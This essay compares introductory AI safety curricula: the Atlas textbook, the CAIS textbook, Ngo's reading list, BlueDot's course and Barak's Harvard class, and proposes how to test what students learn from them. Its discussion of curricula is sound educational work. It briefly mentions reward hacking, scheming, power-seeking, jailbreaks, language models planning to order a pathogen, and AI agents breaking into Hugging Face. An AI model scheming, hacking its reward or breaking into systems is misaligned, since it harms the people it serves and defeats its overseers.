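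A reviewer could usefully apply the same criteria to the two textbooks. To check for commercial entanglements, the reviewer would ask whether Hendrycks's work for AI companies affected what he wrote, since Edson describes him as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. To assess framing, the reviewer would consider that both publishers campaign for stricter rules on AI. A careful reader would also catch mistakes such as Hendrycks's two incompatible answers about which project a city should fund.

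### How to measure what students learn

Reviewers can establish whether a book is accurate and clear, but researchers have to test students to find out whether they learn from it. In the simplest study, students would take one test before the course and another after it.

The questions should describe cases that neither book uses, because a student may remember that a boat went round in circles without recognising the same failure elsewhere. For example, a test could describe a customer-service model that is rewarded for ending calls quickly, so it hangs up on people with complicated problems. It could then describe a delivery robot trained in a town where every customer had a blue door, which now takes other people's parcels to houses with blue doors. A student who understood the Atlas would say that the developers should change the reward in the first case, but that this would not help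 in the second.

Some questions should have answers that are less alarming than students expect. An example could be whether the language models' plans for ordering a pathogen would have worked. If a course made students more worried but no better informed, they would do badly on these questions, though they might still give the course excellent ratings.

Students might also learn about AI from the news during a 13-week course, so the study needs a comparison group. Organisers could create one by drawing lots among suitable applicants and offering the others a place in the next round. There seem to be enough applicants, as the organisers of the *Better Futures Fellowship* report 2,361 applicants and just over 1,000 participants in their 11 courses. The study would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect of half a standard deviation.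 The record round of AI Safety Collab was large enough for that.

The organisers would also have to test the people who dropped out. Suppose 100 people start a course. The 50 who finish average 80 per cent on the test, the 50 who leave average 50 per cent, and the comparison group averages 60 per cent. If the organisers tested only the finishers, the course would appear to raise scores by 20 percentage points. The average for everyone who started is 65 per cent, so the gain is 5 points.

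Organisers could separate the effect of the book from that of the discussions by giving some students only the book. If those students did as well as the others, people without access to a course could just read the book. If they did much worse, the publishers should probably spend more on facilitators and discussion guides and less on new chapters.

Careers would be the hardest outcome to measure, because many people who apply for these courses already hope to work in AI safety. If 20 per cent of participants found a job in the field within two years, and so did 15 per cent of the applicants who lost the draw, the course would have raised the rate by only 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small would take about 900 people in each group. That is more than the Atlas's courses teach in a year, so the organisers would have to combine several years of students.

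## Textbooks compared with forum-based reading lists

A trial of the textbooks would most naturally compare them with the forum-based reading lists that newcomers used before. Such a list is an ordered set of links with little connecting text. Most of the links are to papers and to posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum (LessWrong's counterpart for researchers) or the EA Forum. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

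### How people make and use a list

The late 2022 version of Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* is still online in full. Ngo chose 32 core items for seven weeks, put them in order and estimated how long each would take to read. They include forum posts, academic papers, company blog posts, a recorded lecture and a chapter of *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For each week he added an introduction, exercises, discussion prompts and optional readings. Where a text was too long or too hard, he assigned only part of it. For instance, readers who have not studied complexity theory can skip one section of the paper on debate.

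Participants prepared for about two hours a week, then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator. After the seventh week, they had four weeks for a project. According to Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran the programme at first, and its 2021 cohort had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

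Ngo's introductions connect the readings on his list better than the Atlas team suggested. The team complained that students met different terms for the same idea without a guide, but Ngo tells readers in the second week that reward misspecification is also known as outer misalignment, and goal misgeneralization as inner misalignment. The complaint is fairer for the readings themselves, which were written for other purposes and not as a sequence.

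BlueDot Impact, which grew out of EA Cambridge, took over the course. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, by participant Mitchell Reynolds, records the early 2023 version. In that version, governance had its own week, with about 80 minutes of reading, and participants could study agent foundations instead. A few months earlier, governance had two 25-minute readings in a week that also covered agent foundations and careers advice.

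BlueDot is more than a list of links, because it has also published explanations of its own, such as its article on how governments could influence powerful AI. In 2025 the Atlas team praised BlueDot for curating the best existing explanations rather than writing new ones, but that description is no longer quite accurate and may never have been.

*AI Safety 101*, an introductory sequence of posts on LessWrong, went further and became the Atlas. Each post was a draft chapter. For example, Segerie posted the third chapter, *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, on 9 May 2024, told readers how satisfied he was with it, and asked them to point out any major blind spots.

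Other groups have kept the list and changed how people read it. In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) told local groups about a version of the course in which participants do all the reading during a two-hour meeting. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also sets no work outside its weekly meetings. Reading during meetings avoids homework that takes longer than advertised, but it leaves less time for discussion. Ngo's core readings average about 92 minutes a week, which would leave less than half an hour of a two-hour meeting to talk.

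### What each one covers

The table sorts the items on the lists and the chapters of the books by subject, leaving out optional readings. Each item, week or chapter counts once, under its main subject. Interpretability and evaluations count as alignment because people mostly use them to find unwanted behaviour in a model. The last column covers AI in general, careers advice, and chapters on several kinds of risk.

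| Version | Units | Alignment | Misuse | Systemic risk | Governance | Ethics | Background or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's list, late 2022 | 32 core items | 24 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| BlueDot's list, early 2023, weeks 4 to 7 | 4 weeks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *AI Safety 101*, plan of about 2024 | 10 chapters | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| CAIS textbook, 2024 | 8 chapters | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
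| Atlas, September 2025 | 9 chapters | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The Atlas resembles Ngo's reading list much more than Hendrycks's textbook. Alignment accounts for three-quarters of Ngo's items and more than half of the Atlas's chapters, but only one of Hendrycks's eight chapters. Hendrycks's textbook is the only source in the table that gives a whole unit to systemic risk or ethics.

The items and chapters counted here vary greatly in length. Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" takes five minutes to read but counts as much as a 35-minute paper. Length makes little difference to the results for Ngo's list, where alignment takes up 76 per cent of the core reading time and 75 per cent of the items. It matters more for Hendrycks, whose three chapters on systemic risk fill 38 per cent of his chapter pages.

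The column of zeros for misuse is misleading, because both textbooks discuss misuse at length in chapters that also cover other risks. In his draft on strategies, for instance, Segerie compares two ways to deal with it. These are structured access, which Hendrycks also discusses, and "defence acceleration", which means developing protective technology faster than attackers can develop weapons. For example, defenders might use AI to search the world's open-source software for security flaws and repair them first. Segerie points out that structured access creates a systemic risk, because if every company relied on one provider, a fault in its model could affect them all.

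Some items could reasonably be classified differently. Ngo presents Jesse Clifton's work on cooperation failures as a view of governance, but Hendrycks would probably put it with collective action problems. "What failure looks like", a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is partly about a society that gradually loses control by pursuing whatever it can measure. Moving both to systemic risk would still leave 23 of the 32 items under alignment.

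Ngo also sent readers who wanted more on governance to a parallel course with its own curriculum, so his two governance readings are weak evidence of how important the organisers thought the subject was. Still, someone who took only the alignment course would have spent 50 minutes on governance, whereas a reader of either textbook has a full chapter on it without having to apply for a second course.

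### From a list of links to a chapter

The resemblance between the Atlas and Ngo's list is no accident. Grey's one-page summaries of the course readings were one of the starting points of the book, and the Atlas team told donors on Manifund that it had modelled the structure on the course so that groups could switch to the new text easily. Most of the old weeks are still recognisable:

| Ngo's list, late 2022 | Closest Atlas chapters |
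|---|---|
| 1. Artificial general intelligence | Capabilities |
| 2. Goals and misalignment | Specification, Generalization |
| 3. Threat models and types of solutions | Risks, Strategies |
| 4. Learning from humans | Specification |
| 5. Decomposing tasks for better supervision | Scalable Oversight |
| 6. Interpretability | Interpretability |
| 7. Agent foundations, governance and careers | Governance |

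Only the chapter on evaluations has no week of its own on the list.

Like Grey, another reader summarised the readings in 2022, covering most of the core texts and many optional ones between July and September while working full-time in an unrelated job. In *Summaries alignment fundamentals curriculum*, this reader warned that many of the summaries probably contained mistakes but shared them because people had found them useful. The two readers did much of the same work within a year, and Olah and Carter's essay on research debt is about this kind of duplicated effort.

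Grey's team planned to keep summaries in the book, one page for each chapter and one paragraph for each section, and to put algorithms and proofs in appendices. Someone with ten minutes could then see the whole argument by reading the summaries, which is impossible with a stack of papers by different people.

The treatment of faulty rewards shows what changed between the list and the book. The 2022 list introduced the problem in week two, with a 15-minute post by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, but left most of the remedies until week four. Week four consisted of a lecture on imitation, four blog posts about experiments, a full paper of the student's choice, and a post in which Christiano argues that it is hard to work out what people value even with plenty of data about their behaviour. Together, the seven documents other than the full paper would have taken a student 85 minutes.

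The plan for the book already put the problem and the remedies in one chapter. Grey and Segerie estimate that the published chapter, "Specification", takes 59 minutes. It explains Goodhart's law in the main text, whereas Ngo had left it to an optional reading, and it distinguishes between reward hacking, misspecification and tampering. If their estimate and the course's are both right, and students learn as much from either, the chapter saves each student 26 minutes. The saving could be larger, because participants in Grey's groups complained that the course's estimates were far too low.

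In one of his exercises for week two, Ngo asks why it would be wrong to say that the systems in Krakovna's post show goal misgeneralization. To answer, a student has to realise that those systems did exactly what their rewards encouraged, so the fault was in the rewards. The Atlas explains this distinction to the student. That helps students who would never have worked it out, but those who did work it out would probably remember it better. A teacher could get both benefits by setting the exercise before the chapter.

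### Original authors and a single narrator

The best reason to read original texts is that researchers disagree. In his *Alignment 201 curriculum*, a more advanced list from October 2022, Ngo warned readers not to assume that researchers agree on how useful any research direction is, and encouraged them to develop their own views. He noted that alignment research is often more speculative than research in other fields because it aims to shape systems that do not exist yet.

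Segerie agrees about the state of the field, calling it "pre-paradigmatic" in his draft chapter, meaning that researchers have not agreed on the central problems. He says that some of their agendas seem hopeless to others, and he thinks the field needs more unity. A LessWrong user called alex replied that a wide spread of approaches may be best while so much is uncertain, and anyone reading the post there can see that reply below it. A polished chapter by one team could make the field look more settled than the team believes it is.

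Ngo's core list draws on fewer writers than one might expect, since he or Christiano wrote or co-wrote more than a third of the 32 items. The sharpest exchange is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic researchers, and Christiano, who wrote a reply listing where he agreed and disagreed. Both texts are optional and together take 80 minutes, so a busy participant who read only the core would have missed the argument that best shows how much serious people disagree.

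Textbook authors can also report how views of an argument have changed. The first optional reading in Ngo's second week is a talk on a theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues, who proved that many agents would tend to seek power. By May 2024, Segerie was telling readers that Turner now considered the theorem a poor way to think about the problem. The talk does not include this change of mind, so a student who knew only the list might go on citing the theorem as strong evidence.

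It is also harder to keep a reading list at one level of difficulty. Ngo's participants did not need to know machine learning, but he expected some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation. He advised readers with little background in reinforcement learning to skip the formal definitions in one paper. A group of beginners can manage with that advice and a good facilitator, but someone reading alone will probably find a textbook easier, despite a few difficult passages such as Hendrycks's formula for social welfare.

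In its one direct comparison, the Atlas team told donors that 90 per cent of participants in the ML4Good bootcamps preferred a test version of its book to BlueDot's materials. It also said that students who could choose between a list of links and a single text overwhelmingly chose the text. These claims are plausible, especially since groups in Germany and Russia had started using the draft without being asked. However, Segerie founded ML4Good, the team did not say how many participants answered, and people may prefer a text simply because it is less work. Some of the extra work of reading original sources is wasted, but some is practice at reading research, which future researchers need.

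### Readers who doubt the danger

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety objected that most existing materials assumed readers were unusually open to the idea that AI could threaten human survival. That assumption is a serious fault in materials meant for engineers who think the idea is far-fetched.

Ngo's list partly supports this. None of the core readings argues that the danger is small, one is about careers in alignment, and Ngo designed the final project to help participants take a first step towards contributing to the field. But he also asked participants how the prediction of transformative AI could turn out false, and how persuasive they found a comparison between advanced AI and the arrival of aliens. Sceptics would be welcome in the discussion but would have to supply most of the counterarguments.

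The case for reading originals does not really answer the Center's objection, because a reader can read many authors who all take the danger seriously. But originals do give sceptics something specific to argue with. A reader who finds one of Christiano's arguments weak can blame Christiano and move on to someone who makes a better one, whereas a weak argument in a textbook may put the reader off the whole subject.

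*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, which Vael Gates posted on 28 December 2022, describes a small pilot survey of how researchers outside the field react to such texts. Gates and Collin Burns randomly selected people who had published at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and about 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

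Combining the three ratings, Gates and Burns ranked the materials as follows:

1. "More Is Different for AI", by Jacob Steinhardt
2. "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI", by Gates
3. "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns", by Sam Bowman
4. "Frequent arguments about alignment", by John Schulman
5. "Of Myths and Moonshine", by Stuart Russell
6. "Current work in AI Alignment", by Christiano
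7. "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", by Ajeya Cotra
8. "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", by Joe Carlsmith

The participants tended to prefer technical pieces that machine learning researchers had written for their colleagues. Several commented that they wanted more empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns noted that the three lowest-ranked pieces, by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, were popular among effective altruists.

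Ngo had already included two posts from Steinhardt's series in his core readings and listed Cotra's essay and a report by Carlsmith as optional. By this measure, he chose well for an audience of engineers.

The exact order of the ranking is unreliable. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of about 0.2. A commenter on the EA Forum version calculated that if the two were equally popular, a gap at least that large would appear 29 per cent of the time. That figure is rough because the calculation treats the scores as coming from two separate groups, although the same people rated both pieces. The difference between the top and bottom of the ranking is more believable than the differences between adjacent pieces.

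The design had other weaknesses. Everyone received the readings in the same order, beginning with Russell and Bowman, so the early ones could have affected reactions to the later ones. Participants also knew who had written each piece. One commenter on LessWrong suspected that readers call an argument "speculative" when a stranger makes it and "insightful" when a respected colleague does, and proposed repeating the survey with the names swapped. Gates thought status probably mattered. One of the items was a talk by Gates, and participants probably knew that Gates was running the survey, although Gates found them quite willing to be critical.

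More importantly, readers can like a text without changing their minds. Steinhardt says little about existential risk in the posts that ranked first, so readers may have liked them because they found less to object to. A commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real research field. Gates and Burns could have measured persuasion by asking participants how worried they were before and after each reading.

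They did not include either textbook, as both came out later. If their result holds, a machine learning researcher might prefer Grey and Segerie's chapter on evaluations, which describes many experiments, to Hendrycks's chapter on ethics. Hendrycks's chapter on safety engineering might still appeal to such a reader, because it starts from aircraft and chemical plants and requires little sympathy with science fiction. One commenter suggested testing "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a paper Hendrycks had written with Steinhardt, Schulman and Nicholas Carlini, which would have been a fairer test of his approach to engineers.

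### Three ways to stay current

A printed book cannot change after publication. Hendrycks's main text dates from 2024, and corrections are up to him and his publishers. He has updated some of the material in the abridged Coursera course instead.

The Atlas team can replace one chapter at a time. They write in Google Docs, where reviewers can comment on individual lines, and then export the text to the website. They have embedded automatically updating forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website. This can be awkward because a forecast may change while the written explanation of it stays the same. Readers can point at a technical term to see a definition from AI Safety Info, a site of short questions and answers.

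Besides papers and posts, the AI tools in their newer process search think-tank reports and the materials of other courses, including those of CAIS and BlueDot. The team then writes the chapter. Their 2025 application on Manifund gives the chapter on generalization as an example of a revision. They wanted to draw on wider research into why training favours some solutions over others, add more experiments and separate situational awareness from scheming. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. A system could have that knowledge without scheming, so a chapter that blurs the two would teach students to treat the knowledge itself as a sign of scheming.

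This process is slow because each section takes at least 20 hours of work. The team planned to update all nine chapters over a year, so even on schedule, some chapters would be nearly a year old when the last one was ready. Some outdated text also remains even though it can be revised, such as the passage on Biden's executive order in the revised governance chapter. Ryan Kidd, who gave the project its first grant, thought it should be continually updated and might work best as a wiki. He also thought it would eventually need long-term funding and a permanent home.

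An organiser can replace a link in a few minutes. Eight of Ngo's 32 core items included something published in 2022, the year he revised the list, and he marked the old copy as obsolete when a new one was ready. But the exercises depend on the readings, so replacing Krakovna's post would also mean writing a new question to replace the one about goal misgeneralization.

A new label doesn't guarantee new content either. MAIA called its second topic "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" in spring 2026 and "Trends & Timelines" that summer, but kept the description word for word. Students can better judge how current a list is by the dates of its readings.

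### A university course built on current readings

Boaz Barak's Harvard course, CS 2881R, falls between a reading list and a textbook. Students read papers and reports before each class and discuss them online. In class they hear a textbook-style lecture, and a group of students presents an experiment. In *CS 2881R*, Barak (2025) writes that students needed to be comfortable with proofs, probability and Python, and able to train a basic neural network, so the course was far more demanding than the cohort courses.

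LessWrong still had a part in it, because Barak asked forum users what to include. In *Call for suggestions*, they recommended items such as the scenario *AI 2027* and research on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. But most of the readings he set came from outside the forum. The readings for the lecture on training language models were all technical papers, including the ones on InstructGPT, Constitutional AI and DeepSeek-R1. For the lecture on AI that improves itself, he set a presentation, an essay and two reports by Epoch AI.

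By the rule used in the table above, three of the 13 lectures in autumn 2025 were on alignment, two on misuse, two on systemic risk, one on governance and five on background or mixed subjects. Barak gave misuse more separate attention than any of the lists or books did, with one class on jailbreaks and security and another on military uses and surveillance. The course may have dropped a governance class, since its website lists regulation, standards and audits as the topics for "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion", and these look like leftovers from a different lecture.

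Students heard from ten guest lecturers, and so heard more points of view than a single textbook team could offer. But eight of them worked for AI companies, including four from OpenAI, where Barak also works. He disclosed this conflict of interest and said he would count it as a success if graduates went to work on safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors. Even so, an OpenAI employee taught the class on content policies, and OpenAI's chief economist taught the one on AI's economic effects. A regulator or a trade unionist might have given students different answers.

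Students gave the course an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025). The rating comes from 35 of the 65 students. If the other 30 would have given an average of 3.5, the class average would be 4.0, though missing responses probably raise the ratings of the department's other courses too. Like the Atlas's ratings, this one measures satisfaction rather than learning.

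Barak is teaching the course again in autumn 2026, with changes to the first weeks. In 2025, the second class covered training language models, and Carlini helped teach the third, on jailbreaks and security. This year, according to the blog Windows on Theory (2026), Carlini taught the second class, on 10 September, about what AI can do in hacking. Barak's lecture on training moved to 17 September and now also covers inference, the running of a model after training. The hacking class came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, sooner than either textbook team could have produced a new chapter.

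A course like this depends heavily on the people who run it. The head teaching assistant of the 2025 course published advice and materials in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* to help other universities start their own, but few of them could get Carlini to lecture. Students write up the classes for the blog, which gives outsiders some of the connecting prose that a reading list lacks. Undergraduates who are still learning the subject helped write the notes on hacking, so the notes are less reliable than a chapter that specialists have revised.

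Other teachers can combine these sources. For 2026–27, the Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Canada, suggests Hendrycks's textbook alongside lecture notes from Harvard, Cornell and Toronto. The course spends one week on decision theory and mathematical models of agency, topics that overlap with the agent foundations chapter the Atlas team planned but left out.
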